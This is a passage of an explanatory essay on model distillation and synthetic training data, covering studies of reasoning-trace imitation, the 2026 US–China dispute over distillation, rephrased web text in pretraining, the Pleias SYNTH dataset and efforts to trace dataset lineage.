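### Did the traces add a skill or bring one out?

Both teams doubt that their students learned to reason from so few examples. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model acquired the ability while pretraining on trillions of tokens that included a lot of reasoning, and that their thousand examples merely activated it. Ye and colleagues proposed the same explanation and tested it by training Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and architecture, on their 817 examples. It then scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, and 60.4% on MATH500,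 a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 94.8%.

The newer model was pretrained on better data, particularly in mathematics and code, so the result supports their explanation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the two models also had different post-training and the scores compared are final scores rather than gains.

The s1 results support the same conclusion. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still show a student model how to work through a problem, though it is a poor source of mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 examples. It scored 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the model trained on the selected 1,000, a difference well within the margin of error. If the students had been gaining knowledge from the traces, 59 times as many examples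 should have helped more.

Learning a new habit, such as checking its work, can raise a model's scores without adding to its knowledge. As a simplified example, suppose a math problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will get all 20 right 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it learns to check its work and corrects half of its mistakes, each step comes out right 95% of the time and the whole solution 36% of the time. If it corrects three quarters of them, the whole solution comes out right 60% of the time.

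This may be why imitation worked so much better in 2025 than in 2023. In both cases the students picked up their teacher's style. Copying a confident tone doesn't make a student's answers more accurate, but copying the style of a reasoning trace includes learning to check its work, which helps it correct mistakes.

The s1 model's score rose with the number of tokens it spent on thinking, as o1's did, but this pattern is not evidence of what the model learned from its teacher, Gemini. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that had not been distilled. The pattern came mainly from cutting the thinking short, which lowers the score, and only a little from extending it. s1's gain from 26.7% to 50.0% still needs an explanation.

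Other findings are harder to explain by activation alone. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five grades, giving the highest grades to solutions with clear structure and frequent self-checking. Student models trained on the best grade beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME. Training on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, lowered the score from 16.5% to 6.5%. The content and form of the demonstrations therefore matter, and not just any thousand examples would have worked.

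DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning is the strongest evidence that a teacher adds something. Reinforcement learning can work only with solutions that the model already finds some of the time. After more than 10,000 steps of it, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0%, less than it should have if everything it needed had been latent in the model. Training the same model on R1's traces raised the score by a further 25.6 points, perhaps because the traces contained approaches that it would seldom have found by itself. However, a longer or better run might have narrowed the gap, and Guo and colleagues say that small models need enormous computing power to get far with reinforcement learning.

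The most likely explanation combines the two views. The student gets its facts and techniques from pretraining, and the traces teach it effective ways of using them, some of which it would not have found unaided. The Berkeley conclusion about base models therefore still holds, but its practical meaning has changed. By 2025 anyone could download a base model that had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and developers could then gain a lot from imitation with relatively little effort.

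### What imitation takes over from people

The dataset for R1's students consists of 800,000 generated examples. The human work came earlier, when Guo and colleagues trained R1. They used 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, each with a known answer, along with 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. They also used bug reports from GitHub, paired with tests to show whether a fix worked.

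To create R1's first demonstrations, human annotators rewrote traces from an earlier model, R1-Zero, in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same way, and people checked the results. A student model that learns from R1 benefits from this work, but a count of the student's data doesn't include it.

The s1 project took its questions from olympiads, past AIME papers, standardised tests such as the SAT and other collections. It also used 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics, which came with handwritten solutions. People had written the problems and expert answers to many of them, but Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model on Gemini's working instead of the human answers. They benefited from whatever demonstrations and rankings Google had paid for to make Gemini good at such problems, while paying only for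 the queries.

Imitation also transfers behaviour that human work produced. The Berkeley student models produced less toxic text the more they imitated ChatGPT, because they learned to decline questionable requests as it does. OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to do this, using ratings it had to pay for. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a developer whose base model is as good as a competitor's can copy the competitor's behaviour without paying for its own annotation. They expected companies that relied on private fine-tuning data for their advantage to be the most exposed to such copying.

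A teacher model can also replace people in grading answers and writing tasks. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so Claude served as a reward model in place of human rankings. Anthropic adds that laboratories may want a stronger model to write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks that human problem-setters would otherwise write. A student that uses these grades and tasks may never train on the teacher's own answers, so even a careful count of copied text would not measure how much it depends on the teacher.

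### The dispute of 2026

By 2026, how much imitation contributes had become a trade policy question. Of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic complained of in February, it attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's requests concerned reasoning and grading, among other things. The other two companies mainly wanted programming, using software tools and other skills a model needs to act as an agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

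MiniMax evidently thought the data was worth having, but that doesn't show how much it gained. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not say precisely how much the three companies' models had improved, though it called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial".

Lambert, who also writes the Interconnects newsletter, estimated the data at 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of it for Moonshot and MiniMax, by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least a thousand times the largest sample in the Berkeley study. It is also 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model, so the Berkeley argument that imitation data is too small to matter is now somewhat weaker.

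However, not all of these tokens would have ended up in training. Lambert notes that developers often use many tokens to have a model clean up existing data and keep only a few of them. He compares his total with the 20 billion tokens of demonstrations in Olmo 3, which he helped build, and thinks ten times that amount would be reasonable to use.

Lambert accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doubts that it was crucial. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's share would be at most 4 billion tokens, and he expects its effect on the company's next model to be negligible. He adds that a teacher model's text is tricky to use, because researchers have often seen it make a student model worse for no obvious reason.

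His main argument is about reinforcement learning, which the best models now need at large scale. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes up most of the computing, so a developer can't get that part from another company's model. This is a good argument about copied answers, but it is weaker when Claude is used to write tasks and grade attempts, because those tasks and grades can feed directly into reinforcement learning.

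The US government took a much stronger position in September. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, of taking billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of the companies' effort but don't show how much distillation improved their models.

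The list of teachers also raises a problem of dates. The agencies name twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of them did not exist when those two models came out:

| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3 (student)** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek R1 (student)** | January 2025 |
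| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match exact product names. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, but OpenAI's first model with "nano" in its name came out in April 2025, too late for the original R1. That leaves two or three possible teachers for the original R1, none of them a reasoning model. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from its models, but o1, the obvious source at the time, isn't on the list. GPT-5 and two of the Claude models came out after the agencies' own period ended.

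DeepSeek did release updated versions of both models under the same names during 2025, and the list makes more sense if the agencies meant those. It could also be a record of every model that DeepSeek queried, whatever the purpose. Either way, it can't explain the success of the original R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, that release was widely described as a Sputnik moment because R1 seemed to match o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. The agencies call the published cost misleading because it leaves out the data taken from American models, but their own list gives little support to that objection for the original R1.

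The dates for other companies fit better. The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o. The newest teacher model they list for StepFun, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, within the period they give. They also say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro for M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a month after M2 came out, so it could have contributed only to an update.

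China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used around the world. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

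American sources support the point that distillation is common practice. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese ones. He also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when asked in testimony whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Nvidia's case is only partly comparable, because anyone can download the Chinese models it used, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

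In November, Reuters reported more evidence from China after reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

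The documents show that the practice is widespread and partly public, but not how much it matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models even though it had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's figures. If those exchanges mattered most, MiniMax, with almost 90 times as many, should have been well ahead. The comparison is only suggestive, because DeepSeek may have relied more on other teacher models. Sokhansanj supports laws that would help companies share information about distillation campaigns, but wants researchers,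 perhaps at a US government institute, to measure what distillation contributes before anyone imposes stronger restrictions.

A proper measurement would train the same base model with and without the teacher's data, as DeepSeek did with Qwen2.5-32B. The public evidence in the dispute consists instead of exchanges, tokens and documents. It is good evidence that imitation saved several companies time and money, especially in programming and agent work, but it doesn't show that imitation is the core of their progress. The parties also have interests in the dispute: Anthropic sells the model being imitated and campaigns for export controls, Lambert builds open models with distilled data, and both governments are defending an industry.

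### Imitation through the web

A developer can also imitate a proprietary model without meaning to. Guo and colleagues state that DeepSeek pretrained V3's base model, which R1 is also built on, using ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. They say they did not deliberately include any such text in the last phase of pretraining.

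They don't say how much of it there was, but if one token in a thousand came from such answers, V3 would have been trained on about 15 billion tokens of them, a hundred times the largest sample in the Berkeley study. The Berkeley team had found its ChatGPT conversations on public sites, where a web crawler could find similar ones. A developer who counts V3's pretraining data as human because it came from the web would overlook the model-written text in it, which is the opposite of overlooking the human work behind synthetic data.

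The acknowledgement also complicates the idea that reasoning traces bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining, since some of those abilities may have come from other models' outputs. Guo and colleagues tried to rule this out with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have included a reasoning model's traces. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Evidently, a model can become much better at reasoning without training on such traces. But the training data could still have included ordinary ChatGPT answers, which people had been posting since late 2022.

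## How much human text lies behind synthetic pretraining data?

Unlike DeepSeek with V3, many developers now deliberately add synthetic data to pretraining, in far larger quantities than in post-training. A recent pretraining collection can contain several trillion synthetic tokens. Most of this text is based on human documents, because developers usually have a model rewrite web pages. A smaller part is generated from little more than a topic.

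### One web page, two methods

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, call the first method source rephrasing and the second generator-driven. The generator is the model that writes the text. In rephrasing, it receives an instruction and a whole document d, and samples its output y from

p_θ(y | instruction, d)

In the generator-driven method it receives only k, which may be a keyword, a topic or an outline:

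p_θ(y | instruction, k)

As in the formulas for Magpie, θ stands for the generator's weights, which have to supply whatever is missing from d or k.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on pages from Common Crawl and printed some of the results. One page advertises an intercooler, a part that cools the air on its way into a turbocharged engine, for Porsche 911s built between 1978 and 1989. According to the seller, it has twice the cooling area of the original part and 35% more than any rival. It fits in the original position with minor modifications and comes in silver or black, though black takes two weeks.

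Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, rewrote this page as an encyclopedia-style article and as a list of questions and answers. Both versions keep the figures, the model years and the two colours, but the model also introduced mistakes. It said the original part had "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", although the original part is the stock unit. The seller had written that the cooler "bolts in", and the model misread "bolts" as a noun and wrote a question about where to install them. Nearly everything correct in the two versions came from the seller's text.

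The textbook method that Kang and colleagues used has two steps. The generator reads a page and writes an outline for a ten-chapter book on its subject. It then writes each chapter from the outline alone, for an audience such as college students, and often adds exercises. From the same advertisement, a chapter might begin like this invented example:

> Compressing air heats it, and hot air is less dense than cool air at the same pressure. An intercooler removes some of this heat before the air reaches the engine, so each cylinder takes in more oxygen. Exercise: an intercooler cools compressed air from 120°C to 60°C at constant pressure. By how much does its density rise? Answer: 18%, because 393 K ÷ 333 K = 1.18.

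The chapter keeps none of the seller's figures. Its physics and calculation come from what the generator learned in pretraining, much of it presumably from textbooks and web pages that people wrote. A reader could check the rewritten article against the advertisement, but couldn't check the chapter against any particular document.

The outline can also introduce errors that the model writing the chapter cannot correct, because it is not given the original page. A sample outline for a book on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training lists the Gulf Coast League, a baseball league, as one of the team's two training fields.

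### Trillions of rewritten tokens

Nvidia built one of the first large collections of rephrased text. According to *Nemotron-CC* (2024), the company took 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, removed duplicates and had models rewrite part of what was left. The result contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original pages and 1.9 trillion of generated text. Generated text makes up nearly half of a smaller selection of the best material. Nvidia used the full collection to pretrain a family of models. *Nemotron-H* (2025) explains that rephrasing was also used to improve low-quality pages that a filter might otherwise have discarded.

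For a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rewrite pages of the next lower quality grade. The pages came from 110 snapshots, and the rewriting followed five different instructions. The company also translated pages from nine languages into English. After training had begun, it found that its quality filter had given high scores to some translated advertisements and small talk.

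The largest of these projects produced training data for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights from the American company Arcee. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), DatologyAI, a data-curation company where Maini and colleagues work, generated about 6.5 trillion tokens from English web pages, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code.

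| Model or dataset | Generated text | Starting material |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, December 2024 | 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens | Web pages |
| Phi-4, December 2024 | About 55% of training tokens | Seeds from web pages, books and code for most of it, whole web pages for the rest |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Unpublished share of 15.5 trillion tokens | Knowledge and mathematics texts |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | 2.1 trillion new tokens from one group of pages | Web pages |
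| Trinity Large, February 2026 | Over 8 trillion tokens for a mix of 20 trillion | Web pages and code files |

If all the text that DatologyAI generated went into Trinity's mix, it made up about 40% of the mix. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, an introduction for general readers, gives a higher figure, with more than 10 trillion generated tokens alongside 10 trillion from the web. Arcee's report is probably the better source because it breaks its total down by type. Arcee trained Trinity on a 17-trillion-token sample of the mix.

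Abdin and colleagues report that generated text other than web rewrites supplied 40% of Phi-4's training tokens, the largest share of any source. That text came from a collection of only about 290 billion tokens, which training went through almost 14 times. Rewritten web pages supplied another 15% of the training tokens.

Except for Phi-4's, these figures count reworked human documents. Sirovatka and colleagues describe rephrasing web text and code, and using similar methods for the other languages. Together these make up essentially all of Trinity's synthetic data. But the number of generated tokens does not show how much human text went in. Nvidia's five instructions could turn one page into five new texts, so the 2.1 trillion generated tokens may come from much less source text. Some of the source pages are probably machine-written too, as in DeepSeek's web data.

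### Rewritten text works best alongside the original

To measure what the two kinds of generated text contribute, Kang and colleagues pretrained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens. The training data was unfiltered web pages, web pages rewritten by Mistral-7B-Instruct, generated textbooks, or a mixture of web pages and one kind of generated text. They judged the models by their average loss per token (lower loss means better prediction) on held-out collections such as Wikipedia, books, court documents and scientific papers.

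For models with 1 billion weights, they fitted a curve to the results for each mixture:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, and B and β determine how quickly the loss falls as D grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of that kind. Curves fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

| Training data | Result compared with web pages alone |
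|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web pages | Same loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens at larger budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web pages | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Suppose a model needs 100 billion tokens of web pages to reach a certain loss. If one third of its training tokens were rephrased text, it would need 10 to 20 billion tokens in total, including 7 to 13 billion from original pages. The rephrased text is also made from source pages, so the model would still depend on human text, but it would need far less of it.

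The saving is probably smaller for a developer who already selects pages carefully, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered pages, and rewriting a messy page as a clear article partly cleans it. They also judged their mixtures by loss rather than by testing what the models could do.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used benchmarks instead. In a typical experiment, a model rewrote good educational pages from FineWeb, a filtered web collection. A new student model with 1.2 billion weights then trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The score averages 12 benchmarks but is not the percentage of correct answers, so only differences between scores matter. Varying the random seeds typically changed the score by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

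| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| A table with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The good FineWeb pages scored 11.82 without any rewriting. DCLM, the best of the unmodified web collections, scored 13.77.

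Mixing in original pages clearly helped three of the four formats and made no real difference to the fourth, mathematics problems. It helped most consistently on tests of everyday common sense such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sentence that sensibly continues a description. Tables alone scored 6.05 on HellaSwag and the half-and-half mixture 7.38, close to the 7.51 of the original pages. Niklaus and colleagues think a generator fails to reproduce the variety of ordinary writing. A page turned into a table, for example, no longer shows how people describe a kitchen or tell a story.

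The quality of the original pages in the mixture mattered too. When the researchers turned low-quality pages into tutorials and mixed them with other low-quality pages, the score was 9.63. Mixing the same tutorials with high-quality pages raised the score to 12.99, which was higher than the score for high-quality pages alone. A developer short of good text may therefore get better results by adding rewritten poor pages than by using only the good pages, but the poor pages are also human text.

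The two teams disagree about the best proportion of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues ran a finer search with about 400 of their models and found that the best proportion was around 30% for rephrased text and lower for textbooks. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80%. The most likely reason is that the teams measured performance differently. Loss on books and articles measures how well a model predicts ordinary prose, while many benchmarks consist of short questions and answers, which rewritten text often resembles. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better pretraining data with data that merely matches the format of the tests.

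### Does the content come from the source?

Rephrasing might help for two reasons. The rephrased text could contain knowledge from the generator, which would make the method a form of distillation. Or the human-written pages could already contain the knowledge, and rephrasing could make it easier to learn.

Maini and colleagues compared the possibilities by holding the human text constant. Each of their students had 1 billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of these were good web pages, and only the other half changed:

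| Second half of the training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The same 10 billion tokens again | 45.5 |
| 10 billion further tokens of web text | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the pages | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| The pages rephrased | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb, the company's full method | 50.4 |

Cosmopedia is a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mistral's Mixtral model wrote from prompts on chosen topics, with extracts from the web as seeds. Generating its 25 billion tokens took more than 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to Niklaus and colleagues. Summaries from a smaller model, which had 8 billion weights and was simply asked to summarise the text, did almost as well as Cosmopedia, and a chart in the same report gives both methods 46.8%. A faithful summary adds no information to the original page, so Maini and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit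 of generated textbooks comes from packing existing information into fewer words.

Rephrasing the same pages helped more than adding 10 billion tokens of new human text. This doesn't show that rewritten text can generally replace new writing, because the student models were small and trained on little data, and DatologyAI sells this kind of data curation. Other experiments show that fresh text can matter a lot. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model with 400 million weights averaged 48.4% on nine benchmarks when trained with unlimited unique text. When trained repeatedly on the same 0.4 billion tokens, it stopped improving after about 14 passes, at 43.6%.

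Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 tests the effect of form more simply. Moonshot trained one version of a model on the same encyclopedia text ten times and another on ten different rewritings of it, once each. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the first version scored 23.8% and the second 28.9%. The rewritings were supposed to keep the facts unchanged, so the model apparently learned those facts better from varied wording than from exact repetition.

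The size of the generator offers another way to separate the two explanations. A model with 27 billion weights knows far more than one with 1 billion. If students were mainly learning what the generator knew, the larger one should produce much better training data. Niklaus and colleagues tried five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, which turned web pages into mathematics problems with solutions:

| Weights in the generator | 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
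|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, student with 1.2 billion weights | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| All benchmarks, student with 6.2 billion weights | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |
| SQuAD only, smaller student | 44.42 | 53.81 | 46.03 | 43.39 | 42.08 |
| GSM8K only, smaller student | 10.60 | 12.36 | 13.51 | 13.96 | 14.30 |

Making the generator larger than 1 billion weights did not consistently raise the overall score, even for the larger student. Other studies found a somewhat higher threshold. Kang and colleagues found that a Llama 3 generator with 8 billion weights was better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. In tests by Maini and colleagues, generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights led to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%.

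A generator's general ability also poorly predicted how useful it would be. Maini and colleagues had four models rephrase the same text, and the one with the lowest benchmark score, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training data. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face. When it was asked for mathematics problems, 23% of its texts contained no digits, and only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen3 at the same size. Yet across the four formats, students trained on SmolLM2's texts averaged 16.55, while those trained on Qwen3's averaged 14.49. The researchers attribute this to variety, because Qwen3 began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same few characters. If the students had mainly needed correct new mathematics from their generator, they should have done better with Qwen3.

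These results suggest that rephrased text takes its content mainly from the human source, and that the gain from rephrasing comes mainly from the new form. There are several reasons to be cautious about this inference, though.

The instructions in a prompt limit what a large generator can contribute. One of Nvidia's prompts, which Niklaus and colleagues also used, includes the instruction "Do not add or alter details." A generator that follows it cannot pass on its extra knowledge. The result therefore applies to faithful rewriting and not to textbooks that a model writes from an outline, because there the model has to supply the content from its own knowledge. Even among rewriting methods, a more open-ended one needed a bigger model. Guided Rewrite, a prompt for the generator to think like an expert and improve on a draft, scored 13.7 with 1 billion weights and 14.6 with 4 billion, after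 which it too levelled off.

The last two rows of the table show another exception. The smallest adequate generator leads the largest because of SQuAD, a reading test in which any answer appears in the passage provided. Average scores on the other 11 benchmarks are about the same for all generators with at least 1 billion weights. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rises with each increase in generator size. A web page may contain the numbers for a problem but rarely the solution, so the generator has to work one out. The generator's ability does seem to matter when the new form needs content that the source lacks.

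A small generator has also been trained on a lot of text. Google pretrained the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as Niklaus and colleagues' students were trained on. It could be passing on grammar, common facts and ways of explaining things that every competent model has learned, and comparing generators of different sizes would not detect this. Maini and colleagues ran into this problem in another experiment, where they had a model continue web texts instead of rewriting them. The continuations helped the student as much as the same amount of new human text. Maini and colleagues point out that the generator had been trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in the experiment and may have added knowledge from that training.

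If the content comes from the source, better sources should also give better results, and in some tests they did. Tutorials made from high-quality pages scored 14.30 and those made from low-quality pages scored 12.99, with the same good pages mixed into both. But lists of frequently asked questions scored almost the same, at 14.45 and 14.39. "Quality" here is a classifier's rating of how educational a page is, and a page that rates poorly, such as the intercooler advertisement, can still contain plenty of facts for a model to turn into questions.

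Synthetic data depends most clearly on human text when it is made from documents that the generator cannot have been trained on. DatologyAI rephrased legal material belonging to the publisher Thomson Reuters and reports that further training on the resulting collection raised a model's score on legal benchmarks by 5 percentage points. The company doesn't separate the effect of rephrasing from the effect of the documents, but anything the model learned about the documents' specific contents must have come from the lawyers and editors who wrote them.

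### SYNTH, a dataset grown from Wikipedia

Most developers train on a mix of web pages and generated text, as these studies recommend. The French company Pleias instead trained two small models entirely on generated text. *SYNTH* (2025) presents the models and their training dataset, also called SYNTH, which Niklaus and colleagues put at 80 billion tokens.

SYNTH starts from Wikipedia's "vital articles". Over two decades, thousands of volunteers have chosen the subjects that every encyclopedia should cover and arranged them in five levels, from a list of the 10 most important articles to a list of 50,000. Pleias took all 50,000 and added articles in specialised fields such as physics, chemistry and law, bringing the total to about 58,000. If these articles average 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, SYNTH is nearly 300 times as long as its main source.

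Producing so much text takes more than simple paraphrasing. In one part of the dataset, models write questions that an article answers, along with the reasoning that leads to the answer. In other parts, they answer questions using up to ten sources at once, translate and correct texts, hold conversations, or write stories under constraints such as avoiding the letter "e". For arithmetic, Pleias collected about 3,000 existing exercises and varied the numbers.

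The generator is given the article, or the final answer to an exercise, but writes its reasoning as though it had to work the answer out. In an invented example, the article says that Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. The generator might then write a passage that mentions her work on radioactivity, connects it with the physics prize, moves on to her later isolation of radium and arrives at the two dates. Wikipedia's volunteers supplied the dates, while the generator supplied the steps, having learned from other people's writing how such an explanation goes.

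Pleias gives several reasons for this approach. The factual claims are based on Wikipedia, so in principle a person can trace each one to an article. The articles' open licence lets the company publish the dataset together with its sources. The training text concentrates on reasoning and selected knowledge, so little of a small model's training goes to irrelevant web text. The larger of the two models, Baguettotron, has 321 million weights and trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. Pleias calls it the best of its size across tests of general knowledge, mathematics and answering questions from several documents, and says that comparable models needed 10 to 50 times as much data. The final training runs took less than 1,000 hours of processor time. The company does not expect the method to produce a "gpt-5 at home", at least not yet.

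SYNTH did much worse in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, who trained the same student on several existing datasets:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Web pages | 13.77 |
| Nvidia's high-quality synthetic data | Rephrased web pages | 13.54 |
| FineWeb, high-quality part | Web pages | 11.82 |
| Cosmopedia | Generated from topics and web extracts | 10.33 |
| SYNTH | Generated from Wikipedia articles | 10.03 |
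| FineWeb, low-quality part | Web pages | 8.83 |

The two datasets in which the generator composed most of the text scored lower than rephrased pages and all but the worst web pages. SYNTH was especially weak on everyday common sense, scoring 4.71 on HellaSwag against 9.25 for DCLM, probably because it was built from an encyclopedia, which contains little about everyday events.

This test did not use SYNTH as Pleias intended. The student trained on 21 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as Baguettotron. All the benchmarks were in English, but about 20% of SYNTH is in other languages. The scoring method compares the probabilities of short answers, so a model trained to reason at length has no chance to do so. The results show that SYNTH is a poor substitute for web pages in a short, general pretraining run, but not whether it is a good way to train a very small reasoning model.

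SYNTH documents its human sources better than most synthetic datasets. Pleias names and republishes the source of every seed text, and it made crediting the generating models a condition of release. It points out that the developers of open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS no longer restrict the use of their output. But crediting these models doesn't identify the human writing behind them, because they learned from collections of web text that their developers have not published. A reader can trace a date in SYNTH to a Wikipedia article but can't find out whose writing shaped the explanation around it.

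## Can the ancestry of a dataset or model be traced?

Pleias published the source of every seed text in SYNTH, but most developers document their sources less systematically. A typical post-training dataset combines several earlier ones, each with its own sources described in a paper, blog post or web page. The full record of the datasets and models behind a dataset is its data lineage. Some researchers have tried to reconstruct this lineage from documents, and others have looked for traces of a teacher model in its student.

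### A family tree of post-training datasets

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents to read the documents. They started from 83 popular datasets for mathematics, code, science and general use on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. Each dataset goes through four steps:

1. A sourcing agent reads the dataset's page and finds links to papers, code repositories and blog posts.
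2. Extracting agents fetch these documents and summarise them.
3. Tracing agents work out which of the datasets mentioned actually went into the new one, leaving out those that its developers used only for testing or comparison. For each source they record the kind of use, a confidence level and the supporting passage.
4. An aggregation agent merges duplicate records, matches informal names to exact ones and removes impossible links, such as a source that is newer than the dataset made from it.

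Every source found this way then goes through the same steps. The search stops at datasets that have no identifiable source or date from before 2020, and people check the low-confidence links. Tracing the 83 datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

Two collections of human-written problems have the most descendants. Nineteen datasets draw directly on the competition problems in MATH, and 14 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. NuminaMath, which grew partly out of these two, has 13 direct descendants. In code, the most reused datasets are collections of programming problems, led by TACO with 11 and APPS with 10. Among general datasets, reuse is less concentrated. The instruction collection FLAN leads with seven, followed by Alpaca with six.

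An earlier version of the graph, in *OpenDataArena* (2025), started from 70 datasets and reached 411, with 941 links. The average depth of mathematics datasets, meaning the number of generations behind them, was 5.18 in that version and is 2.92 in the later one. The starting lists differ and the averages may cover different datasets, so depth is only a rough guide. The earlier version also lists 435 sources for one large collection, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which is more than the whole graph contains, so some must be counted more than once.

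Li and colleagues also looked at root datasets, which are not derived from earlier ones. The number of new root datasets for general use fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. They conclude that the collection of basic general-use data has levelled off and that developers now mostly rework existing data.

That may be right, but the method would produce some decline anyway. The agents work backwards from popular datasets, so a new root usually enters the graph only after someone has built on it, and people had little time to build on the roots of 2025. Some of the dates are also unreliable. The graph puts FineWeb in September 2021, although Hugging Face released it in 2024.

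### Copies and leaked test questions

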